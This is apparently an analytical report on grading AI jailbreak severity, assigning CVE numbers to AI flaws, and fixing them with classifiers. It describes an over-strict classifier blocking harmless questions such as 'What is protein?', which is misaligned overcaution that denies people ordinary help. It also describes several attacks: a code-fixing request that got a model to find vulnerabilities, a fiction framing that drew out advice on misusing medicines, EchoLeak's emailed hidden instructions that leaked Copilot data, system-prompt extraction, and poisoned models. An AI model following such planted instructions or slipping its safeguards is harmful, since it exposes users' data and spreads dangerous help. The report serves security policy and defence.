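| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is public or nearly as easy to find |

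Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. For capability gain, the relevant expertise is in hacking. A jailbreak scores higher if its output helps experienced attackers as well as beginners, and lower if most of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that produces superb attack code but needs a very experienced prompter would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

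The grader adds up the points and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Adding points on a scale like this amounts to multiplying risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous. An extra point for breadth and another for ease of weaponization then make it nine times as dangerous. But if an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak, it adds no danger, however broad or easy to weaponize it is. Simple addition would still count its points for breadth and ease, so Anthropic has a separate rule that if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

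The rule is sensible, but it makes the difference between zero and one point for capability gain very important. The other three axes count only if a jailbreak scores at least one point, and it can then receive full marks on all of them. Two graders who disagree only slightly about capability gain could therefore give quite different total scores.

The calculated level is also a minimum. Graders can raise it if they think the axes underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

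- the jailbreak has produced something very serious in its own right, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software;
- nobody can block the jailbreak soon;
- it becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed flaws.

This prevents a company from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing for a lower one. The company can still be lenient when it awards the points, though, and a zero for capability gain is enough to bring the result down to CJS-0.

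None of the axes measures whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. When Anthropic first outlined the four criteria in June, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. It promised to start deploying preliminary defences against such a jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Graders would presumably raise the level for a jailbreak in active use, but active use seems important enough to have a fixed place in the calculation.

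The CJS also covers only cyberattacks, so grading Marek's finding would require rewriting its first axis for medicines. CNAS's four questions, about universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion, apply more widely. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match the CJS axes of breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth has no axis of its own in the CJS and would affect the score only indirectly, for example if a model that works alone saves the attacker effort.

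### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021, and companies around the world hurried to patch their systems.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone jailbreaking a model in December 2021 and getting it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. An attacker would have gained a great deal. The jailbreak might score zero for breadth if it worked only on this vulnerability, but graders could still raise its severity level, because Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers discoveries like Log4Shell.

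Anthropic then imagines the model doing the same thing today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell's own CVSS score, by contrast, is still 10, because CVSS measures the vulnerability itself and an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021. The CJS measures how much the model helped somebody find the vulnerability, so a CJS score makes little sense without a date and a list of the tools the grader compared the model with.

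### Scoring Amazon's report

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a CJS score for the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline. The scores below are unofficial estimates based on Anthropic's and Moussouris's public descriptions of Amazon's report.

| Axis | Public evidence | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested reproduced the one exploit | Zero |
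| Breadth | The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, which were already known or planted for the test | Low, but above zero |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but turning the output into scripts took several manual steps | Low to middling |
| Discoverability | Few people knew the technique on 11 June, but its key phrase was in a headline by 15 June | Zero or close to it at first, then close to full |

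A zero for capability gain makes the result CJS-0, regardless of the other rows. The same reasoning applies in the present-day Log4Shell case, and it supports Anthropic's view that the finding was minor.

That result is uncertain, though, because Anthropic wrote in June that a jailbreak would score "low" on capability gain if weaker models could match it, and low is not necessarily zero. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires. A grader might decide that Fable had saved an attacker some time and award a single point. The other axes would then count, and the jailbreak would have scored higher on 15 June than on 11 June just because more people had heard of it, partly through Moussouris's joke about the T-shirts, even though she considered the finding harmless.

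The jailbreak would score much higher under the administration's version of events. If the dangerous parts of Mythos that Axios's sources mentioned amounted to expert-level help with severe consequences, capability gain would score the full 4 points, and the total would be high even if the technique was narrow and awkward to use.

Nearly all of the disagreement is about one number, which government testers could have measured by testing on harder vulnerabilities. The CJS would not have settled the dispute in June, but both sides might have learned from it what to test.

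The finding looks worse under another of Anthropic's classifications. In the post that introduced the CJS, the company divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, which guide what Fable's classifiers block. They include "benign" (fixing simple or known vulnerabilities), "low-risk dual use" (finding vulnerabilities that other models can find) and "high-risk dual use" (developing exploits). Amazon's researchers started with a benign request and got at least one result in the high-risk dual use category.

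An official who looked at these categories would see that a high-risk activity had got past the safeguards, while an engineer with the comparison results would rate the same jailbreak CJS-0. Both could be right, because a classifier has to decide what to block before anyone knows how useful the answer will be, and the CJS grades the answer afterwards.

### OWASP's, Microsoft's and 0DIN's schemes

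Other organisations had begun scoring AI flaws before Anthropic did. OWASP, a security non-profit, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* described it. AIVSS covers much more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals. It focuses first on AI agents, which can act as well as answer questions. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score, and it has an online calculator.

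Anyone can use such a calculator, so a customer or a researcher could grade a flaw without waiting for the developer. The founding members come from companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and from government bodies such as the National Security Agency. Resilient Cyber recommends AIVSS as the natural place for a common standard, and discloses that its own writer is a founding member.

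Microsoft sorts flaws in its own AI products into three broad groups: manipulating a model's answers, tampering with the model or its training data, and extracting private information from it. It rates them low, moderate, important or critical, the same labels it uses for ordinary software.

These ratings can determine whether a flaw gets a CVE number. The gap in Copilot's audit log did not get one because Microsoft had rated it one step below critical. Korman, who reported the gap, had no independent grader to turn to.

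Microsoft's scheme therefore mostly measures harm to customers and their data, while the CJS measures how much a model helps an attacker. Microsoft could rate a prompt injection that steals a company's emails as critical, but the same attack doesn't fit naturally on the CJS, since nobody has used the model to learn how to hack. Marek's jailbreak doesn't fit either scheme well.

0DIN, an AI bug-bounty programme, has its own numeric score for jailbreaks, also modelled on CVSS. One of the three dimensions in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is "blast radius", or how widely a jailbreak works across models. The CJS doesn't measure this, because its breadth axis counts hacking tasks, not products. CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks it described in 2025 more worrying because they worked on so many services. A score based on capability gain could even fall if a jailbreak works on every model, since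 each model then adds less to what attackers can get from the others.

### Who should do the grading?

Resilient Cyber objects that developers would be grading their own products. The companies drafting the CJS include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which make AI models and would look better if jailbreaks of those models scored low. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software companies maintain their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer a body with wider membership, such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance.

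Developers have some good reasons to be involved in scoring, since they can see the full conversation, repeat the attack and check how often it works. A published scale is also better than a private one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers have been grading reports against criteria that researchers can't see, so a researcher who disagreed with a grade had little basis for challenging it. Under the CJS, a researcher could at least say which axis the company got wrong.

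But capability gain, which can end the scoring, is the hardest axis for an outsider to check. Checking it requires running the same attack on several models and comparing the results, which readers can't do without the prompts. The simplest remedy would be for the developer and the finder to publish their scores for each axis side by side, and for an independent tester to repeat the comparison if they disagree. The finder's score would need checking too, because security vendors benefit from a high one.

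### A baseline that keeps moving

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, which changes with every new model. Anthropic has good reason to measure it this way, because if many public models can find a vulnerability, stopping Fable from finding it barely hinders attackers and makes defenders' work harder.

A score for capability gain can miss danger that builds up in small steps. Suppose a company releases ten models, each slightly better at hacking than the one before. A jailbreak of each new model gives an attacker only a little more than the previous model did, so it scores zero or one, even though the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first.

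Weak safeguards at one company can also lower the severity scores of another company's jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. It is unclear whether a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool under the CJS. If it does, a jailbreak of Fable that offers no more than Grok does would score zero, and xAI could make the same argument by pointing to another weak model. Every company would then have a reason to call its own jailbreaks harmless and no obligation to fix them.

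Attackers may not need a jailbreak. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, gave models 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, broke the rules on 44% of them, compared with less than 16% for every closed model from a leading developer. Their employer, Scale AI, has an interest in the subject because it sells AI testing to businesses. But the figures suggest that a jailbroken closed model should often be compared with an open one that complies more readily. The severity of the jailbreak then depends on how much better the closed model's answers are, which these percentages don't measure.

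The Frontier Model Forum's members use similar comparisons to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and in June 2025 its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* called the choice of baseline an open question. Publishing two CJS scores, one measured against today's tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date, would partly solve this problem. The first would help a company decide what to fix now, and the second would show whether models as a whole were becoming more dangerous.

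### What the model can reach

The same jailbreak could make a customer-service chatbot say something it shouldn't, or make an agent that controls a company's servers shut them down. Resilient Cyber points out that the CJS leaves this difference out, because none of its axes covers what the model can do, which data it can read or how much it does without human approval.

Anthropic could reply that a general score can't cover every customer, because it knows how a jailbreak affects Fable but not what each business has connected Fable to. CVSS handles the same problem by letting organisations adjust the basic score to their own circumstances. In Resilient Cyber's experience, most organisations never adjust it, and the same would probably happen with jailbreaks.

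Scoring each jailbreak in a few standard settings might be more realistic. Anthropic could publish one score for a model that only chats, one for a model that can run code and one for an agent with access to a company's systems. Customers would then only have to choose the setting closest to their own. AIVSS, which focuses on agents, is closer to this approach than the CJS is.

### What went wrong with CVSS

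CVSS is also a discouraging precedent because it predicts attacks poorly. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery, which found that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. Attackers may never use a flaw that is very dangerous in theory, and they often prefer a less severe one that is easy to exploit on many machines.

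Nevertheless, the US government for years set its agencies' repair deadlines by CVSS score. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has now replaced that policy with a decision framework called SSVC, whose factors include whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can automate the attack and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet.

Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 pieces of information, including records of real attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, a team that follows EPSS can get the same protection as one that follows CVSS for about an eighth of the work. EPSS has gaps too, since it can't account for which systems matter most to a particular company.

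The CJS may do somewhat better than CVSS here, because two of its axes measure how easily attackers can obtain and use a jailbreak. But nobody has tested whether jailbreaks with high CJS scores are the ones that criminals use. A jailbreak version of EPSS would require records of real misuse, most of which are in developers' private logs. Until developers share them, a CJS score is best read as an informed opinion about what an attacker could do.

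That still has some value. Even Resilient Cyber, a harsh critic of CVSS, calls it a useful common language. If one company rates a jailbreak CJS-1 and another rates it CJS-4, a government official who hears both ratings will at least know that the companies disagree, and can ask which axis they disagree about.

### The draft since July 2026

Anthropic called the CJS an early draft and invited criticism, but it doesn't seem to have published a revised version. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, listed nothing on jailbreak severity on its *Publications* page as of 10 September. Two months later, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

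Those three criteria closely resemble the first three axes of the CJS, and the four companies Anthropic named as working on its draft all belong to the Forum. The new proposal may well have grown out of the CJS, though it is unclear whether it replaces the CJS or keeps its rules about zero capability gain and raising scores. Wider support among developers would reduce the risk that each company invents its own scale, but it would not address Resilient Cyber's first objection, because the Forum's members would still be grading their own models.

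## Can a flaw in a model get a CVE number?

A severity score is only useful if people agree on which flaw it describes. For ordinary software, a CVE number identifies the flaw. Some flaws in AI products have CVE numbers, but jailbreaks usually don't. Specialists also disagree about whether a model itself can have a vulnerability, or only the software around it.

### How a flaw gets its number

More than 530 organisations can issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). These numbering authorities include software companies, research groups and bug-bounty firms. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to issue a number to the authority whose scope best fits the flaw, often the company that makes the product. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours,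 a supervising body called a Root has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root gets another authority to issue the number.

The CVE programme uses the usual definition of a vulnerability, an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which is a much vaguer criterion. The authorities that assign CVE numbers can't refuse one solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If they can't decide after a serious effort, the programme advises them to issue a number so that people can at least discuss the problem under a common name.

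Each CVE record has to name an affected product and a type of weakness, describe the flaw and link to a public source. CVE-2026-126767, dated 11 November 2026, concerns REMS, a monitoring product with a built-in chat assistant. According to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), a logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck, the security firm that issued the number, credited the finder, listed the affected versions and rated the severity as medium. A day later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added that a proof of concept existed.

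Security teams use CVE numbers mainly to check whether their organisation runs software with known flaws. For example, Expel lists CVE-2026-21852, a flaw that could cause Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to leak data, and advises updating to version 2.0.65. A team can search its computers for older versions and tell managers how many are left. The team can't judge from the number how urgent the job is, as Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July.

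### The software or the model?

NVIDIA makes AI chips, but it also publishes models and the software that runs them. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a model as a file of numbers that a program loads to turn inputs into outputs. On this view, a model that gives a forbidden answer or repeats its training data is still working as designed.

Before giving a flaw in a model a CVE number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property. It would also ask whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because attackers with unrestricted access can trick or copy nearly any model. Numbering each case would only restate that models have these weaknesses.

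NVIDIA compares such attacks to SQL injection, in which the database correctly runs an attacker's query and the fault lies with the application that passed it on. But David C's warning about this comparison applies here too, because an application can block SQL injection completely but can only limit the damage from prompt injection, for example by keeping the model away from private data.

The other position is that if an outsider reads private data, confidentiality has suffered, whether the cause was a coding mistake or a model's ordinary behaviour. The programme's definition fits this view fairly well, since it requires a weakness and a harm but doesn't specify how the weakness works. According to StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, CISA has also recommended something like the CVE system for tracking vulnerabilities in models. StackAware calls this a bad recommendation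 because the CVE list is already noisy and models don't behave the same way every time.

The programme set up an AI working group in August 2024 to advise on such cases. According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the group at first thought a prompt injection generally shouldn't get a number if it only gets past a filter, but can if it exposes personal data or hidden functions. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. It told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. The group doesn't seem to have published a final version of the playbook.

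The table applies both positions and the current rules to three kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | NVIDIA's position | Judging by outcome | The programme's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection that leaks private data from a product | A number for the application | A number | A number |
| A jailbreak that produces harmful text | No number | No number unless it also harms a system or its data | Usually no number |
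| A model file that someone has secretly poisoned | Possibly a number | A number if the file can cause a security breach | A number is allowed but not required |

### EchoLeak and leaked training data

In June 2025 the firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, a prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot could later follow them and leak private company data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and assigned it CVE-2025-32711.

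Both positions support assigning that CVE number. NVIDIA would blame the application for mixing a stranger's email with private files and leaving a way for data to get out. Someone who judges by outcome would consider the leak sufficient reason to assign one. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists a similar case, CVE-2024-3303, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract a private discussion from GitLab, a platform for software developers.

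The positions conflict when private data comes out of the model itself. Suppose a company trains a model on customers' emails and lets anyone download it, and a stranger gets it to output a customer's home address. NVIDIA regards this as normal model behaviour that the surrounding application should guard against. But people who download the model can run it without any guard, so changing one application wouldn't protect the customer. Judging the flaw by its outcome works better here. A record could name the model and version, so a responsible business could stop using it. The flaw would also pass NVIDIA's second test, because other models haven't memorised that address.

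### Jailbreaks

Marek's jailbreak exposed no private data and damaged no system, so it probably wouldn't qualify for a number under either position. To get one, Marek would have to argue that the developer's ban on advice about misusing medicines is a "security policy". That would stretch the term, because the ban protects people from dangerous answers rather than computers from intruders.

Another obstacle is the rule that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule doesn't mention safety classifiers, but it seems to cover them, since their developers expect them to miss some attacks. A universal jailbreak might show that a classifier is fundamentally ineffective, but Marek's single framing, which works 70% of the time on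 one subject, probably doesn't.

The previous wording gave jailbreakers a stronger case for a CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) made an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". In early 2025 picklescan, a tool that checks model files for malicious code, received CVE numbers for techniques that got past its checks. A classifier advertised as detecting certain weapons questions could arguably have fallen under the same exception if it missed some. The 2026 rules drop that example, although a numbering authority could still decide that such a failure qualifies.

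Authorities don't always agree on which flaws qualify for a CVE number. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a flaw that let attackers bypass a chatbot's restrictions and that still received a number. A finder's chances may therefore depend partly on which authority decides.

Numbering jailbreaks would also be awkward. One of CERT/CC's two jailbreaks worked on eight services. Under the rules, products get separate numbers unless they are known to share the vulnerable code, so this jailbreak might need eight. If a developer blocked it and a reworded version got through, the authority would have to decide whether this was a new vulnerability or an incomplete fix of the old one. The rules allow it to issue a new number or keep using the old one.

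### Poisoned model files

An attacker who tampers with a model's training can give it a hidden trigger. For instance, an image classifier might work normally except on pictures that contain a particular mark, which it mislabels. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE number may be useful in such cases, because the poisoned file is a specific object that people can identify and remove. But it thinks checking where models and data come from would often be a better remedy.

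Under the programme's rules, authorities "may" treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, but they must not do so for general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a popular model could therefore qualify, while a file written as malware from the start probably couldn't. Researchers who poison a model purely to demonstrate the danger can't get a number either, because the rules exclude vulnerabilities created deliberately for research or teaching.

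Some model files exploit a flaw in the program that opens them. In CVE-2025-1550, a specially prepared file could make Keras, a widely used AI framework, run an attacker's code while loading the model. NVIDIA would assign a CVE number for such a flaw to the framework, which makes sense because fixing the framework should block the same attack from any file, whereas deleting one bad file leaves users exposed to the next.

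### What OpenAI will number

OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority for its own products. Under the policy it published in November 2025, it generally issues numbers for security vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as an app on a user's computer (OpenAI, 2025). The vulnerability must be exploitable, important and found outside OpenAI's normal internal security work. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, and directs reports of them elsewhere.

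OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. If EchoLeak had affected ChatGPT's web version instead of Copilot, it might not have received a number, even though a leak of private data is an ordinary security failure. The CVE rules forbid refusing a number solely because a product runs in the cloud, but OpenAI could reply that "generally" means it judges each case.

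A finder who disagrees with OpenAI can get a remedy more quickly once the flaw is public. A Root must then make a decision if OpenAI has refused in writing. If the flaw is still secret and OpenAI denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through the programme's dispute procedure. This gives an impatient finder a reason to publish early, which coordinated disclosure is meant to discourage.

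Under the August 2026 rules, an authority must offer a way to request a CVE number without terms that would prevent anyone from issuing it or publishing the record. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide first, and the finder can go to another authority. This helps finders whose only other route is a bounty with a strict non-disclosure agreement, but it does little for people who find jailbreaks, since their findings probably won't qualify for a number.

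The programme has also designed a six-month pilot that would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they find in other people's software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a participant can't number a flaw in a product whose maker is already a numbering authority, so a rival of OpenAI that joined couldn't use the pilot to number a flaw in ChatGPT.

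### Few records name prompt injection

Every CVE record should, if possible, classify the flaw using a separate list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Prompt injection has had its own CWE category, CWE-1427, since version 4.16. The category covers products that build prompts from outside data so that the model can't distinguish this data from the developer's instructions. An employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and the final text included parts of two proposals from 2023.

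CIRCL counted 29 CVE records in this category in mid-November 2026. The whole CVE list gained 48,171 records in 2025 alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

Surely more than these 29 prompt injections have CVE numbers. CWE-1427 is a branch of the older category for command injection, and a numbering authority may choose the older category or another one instead. The official guidance suggests that jailbreaks and hidden instructions from third parties may belong elsewhere. EchoLeak relied on such hidden instructions, so someone who searches only for CWE-1427 may miss some of the most serious cases.

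The count also includes flaws in software around a model, which is where NVIDIA thinks CVE numbers belong. One record is about DeepSeek-Reasonix, a tool whose maker is listed as "esengine", not the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page describes another, about Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A crafted prompt could make an AI agent run code on its host computer without the required human approval, and users could fix this by upgrading to version 0.8.5. A model itself could constantly fall for prompt injections without being counted.

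### When users have nothing to install

GitLab's customers could use the record for CVE-2024-3303 to find out whether they needed a newer version. Copilot's customers had nothing to update after EchoLeak, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. They could still use the CVE number to ask Microsoft whether anyone had stolen their data, search their own records for signs of the attack and decide whether they had to warn anybody.

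The CVE rules recommend publishing and numbering a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to assess their risk or take action, which can mean more than installing an update. By that standard, Microsoft refused a number to a flaw that had a good claim to one, the gap in Copilot's audit log.

Records about hosted products give security teams more to sort through, and ordinary scanners, which look for installed software, can't check a developer's servers. But authorities must tag any record that covers only hosted services, so a team that wants to see only flaws it can patch could filter these out. The extra records are therefore a weak reason to deny CVE numbers to serious leaks.

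A CVE record is also harder to write for a hosted model, because users often can't see which version they are using. The rules allow dates in place of version numbers, so a record could list a service as vulnerable from March until 18 August. The developer would have to supply those dates, since outsiders can rarely tell exactly when a flaw appeared or disappeared.

### A database for measured behaviour

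The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts the jailbreaks that the CVE list mostly leaves out. According to AVID's *Database*, it sorts reports into four types by the strength of the numerical evidence:

- an **issue** rests on one example or a handful;
- an **advisory** draws on several incidents but has no measurements;
- a **measurement** includes data and a metric;
- a **detection** is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or fails a statistical test.

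AVID would class Marek's finding as a measurement because he reported fourteen successes in twenty tries. If he had written only that "the chatbot gave me drug advice", it would be an issue. Unlike a CVE record, an AVID report can therefore show that a flaw appears only some of the time, which answers part of StackAware's objection about unpredictable models.

AVID's first 58 reports for 2026 repeat vulnerabilities that already have CVE numbers. The next 66 describe jailbreaks and prompt injections, and AVID classifies 54 of them as measurements. Many cover several models, so a jailbreak that works on all of them doesn't get a separate number for each.

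The next reports, at least 50 of them, are about one Chinese model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Someone ran Garak, an automated scanner, on the model, and each test has its own report. The number of reports therefore shows how many tests someone ran, and a model with no reports may just not have been scanned. Comparing models requires the results inside the reports.

AVID distinguishes a report of one occurrence from a "vulnerability", which is a failure that keeps recurring. As of March 2026, it had published no new vulnerability records under its current approach because, it said, the definition of an AI vulnerability was still evolving. Readers can therefore look up individual jailbreaks there, but they won't find an agreed list of the underlying weaknesses.

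### The National Vulnerability Database in 2026

A CVE record can be short, so many security teams have relied on the US National Vulnerability Database for more information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, used to try to analyse every record and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. On 15 April 2026, it stopped trying to cover every record.

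NIST (2026) explained that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up. NIST now prioritises some vulnerabilities, including those that attackers are known to be exploiting and those in critical software. It labels the rest "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into the unscheduled group.

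The change applies to all software, but it probably affects AI tools more than most. Many are new products from small companies, so they are less likely to count as critical software. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and lets people request an analysis by email. But somebody has to know about the flaw to make the request, and NIST will act only as its resources allow.

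Until then, users have to rely on what the numbering authority wrote. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record includes a product name in the standard format that scanners can match against installed software. The REMS record gives the name only in ordinary text, so a scanner that depends on the standard format could miss it. CISA still adds a brief assessment to some records, including both of these, but it covers exploitation and impact, not product names.

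NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the authority has already supplied one. When a developer assigns a CVE number to a flaw in its own product, the developer's score may now be the only one that customers see. A customer who thinks the score is too low can ask NIST for a second opinion.

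## Do fixes for reported flaws hold?

A CVE record often lists the version of a program that fixes a flaw. Marek, the pharmacist, can't get such a definite answer about the framing that made a chatbot give advice on misusing medicines. Suppose the company says it has fixed the problem, and he tries the framing 20 more times and it fails each time. If the framing still worked on 13% of attempts, he would see 20 failures in a row about 6% of the time (0.87²⁰), so his test can't quite rule that out. A reworded framing might also work as well as the original did.

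### Four ways to repair a flaw

The company could train the model to refuse, using conversations like Marek's paired with refusals. This would protect every product that uses the model. But training only makes refusal more likely, and a request framed differently from the examples may still get through. In Anthropic's earlier tests, most advanced jailbreaks succeeded against a Claude model protected only by its training.

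A classifier is quicker to change than the main model because the company can retrain it separately. The model keeps its abilities, though, so anyone who gets past the classifier can get the full answer. The classifier will also block some harmless questions.

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. A developer could add a line forbidding advice on misusing medicines, even in fiction, the same day. But the model receives these instructions as text, along with the user's messages, and nothing guarantees that it will give them priority. In SPLX's tests of GPT-5, a basic safety prompt helped a great deal, but a more elaborate one did no better overall.

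The company could also remove the product's access to data or actions. An assistant that can't open a mailbox can't leak its contents, whatever an attacker tells it. This is the most reliable fix for prompt injection, but users lose a feature. It wouldn't fix the flaw Marek found, because the harm there comes from the answer itself.

Developers usually combine several of these. Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 together with safety training, access controls and later analysis of conversations.

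### The classifier built after Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities by asking it to fix code. Within three weeks of the model's release, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still answer in a very small share of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but CAISI doesn't seem to have published its own account of those tests.

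Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. Its staff would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Automated tests could easily run that many. A harder test would be to let people who know about the new classifier try to get round it. The published figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about other techniques.

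When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, so someone who repeated Amazon's experiment might get much the same results unless the model refused. The new classifier makes more sense as protection against people who use the technique to look for harder vulnerabilities, which Opus would miss.

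Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Fable's safeguards were already unusually strict. Soon after launch, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question later got a normal answer.

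Developers can reduce such errors over time. Anthropic has since asked experts to help define harmless uses of biology in more detail and retrained its biology classifier. The company reports that the new version flags far fewer harmless questions and still generally catches harmful ones.

### How a small rise in false alarms adds up

Even a slightly stricter classifier can interrupt many people if attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million programmers each send ten requests a day, and 100 of those 10 million requests use a new jailbreak. The old classifier blocks 1% of harmless requests and never catches the jailbreak, while the new one blocks 1.5% and catches it 99% of the time.

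| Each day | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, out of 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Programmers with at least one false alarm | 96,000 | 140,000 |

The new classifier blocks about 500 more harmless requests for each attack it stops. If each false alarm takes two minutes to deal with, people lose about 17 hours of work per attack stopped. That is worthwhile if the attack would have shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model.

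The last row assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but they probably fall mostly on people whose harmless work looks like an attack, such as those who find and fix vulnerabilities.

### Does the fix weaken defenders?

Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, had warned that nobody could remove the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this had happened. Defenders' requests now go to a weaker model, while attackers can use foreign models or ones that anyone can download. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5, but she expects most organisations that need help will never qualify.

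Moussouris also warned that other US developers would adopt oversensitive filters to avoid becoming subject to export controls too. She cited the 1990s, when the US classed strong encryption as a munition. Browsers and websites used weak encryption instead, and attackers exploited it. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders. Her company helps others manage vulnerabilities, so its customers are among the people affected.

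Anthropic responded to this kind of criticism in July by publishing what its classifiers should and shouldn't block. The company doesn't intend to block debugging, repairing known vulnerabilities, installing patches, analysing logs or taking malware apart to see how it works. It also wants Fable to find vulnerabilities that many other models can find, but for now it blocks a large fraction of such requests as a precaution. It does intend to block requests to write exploits or find vulnerabilities that other models miss, at least until it can better confirm who is asking.

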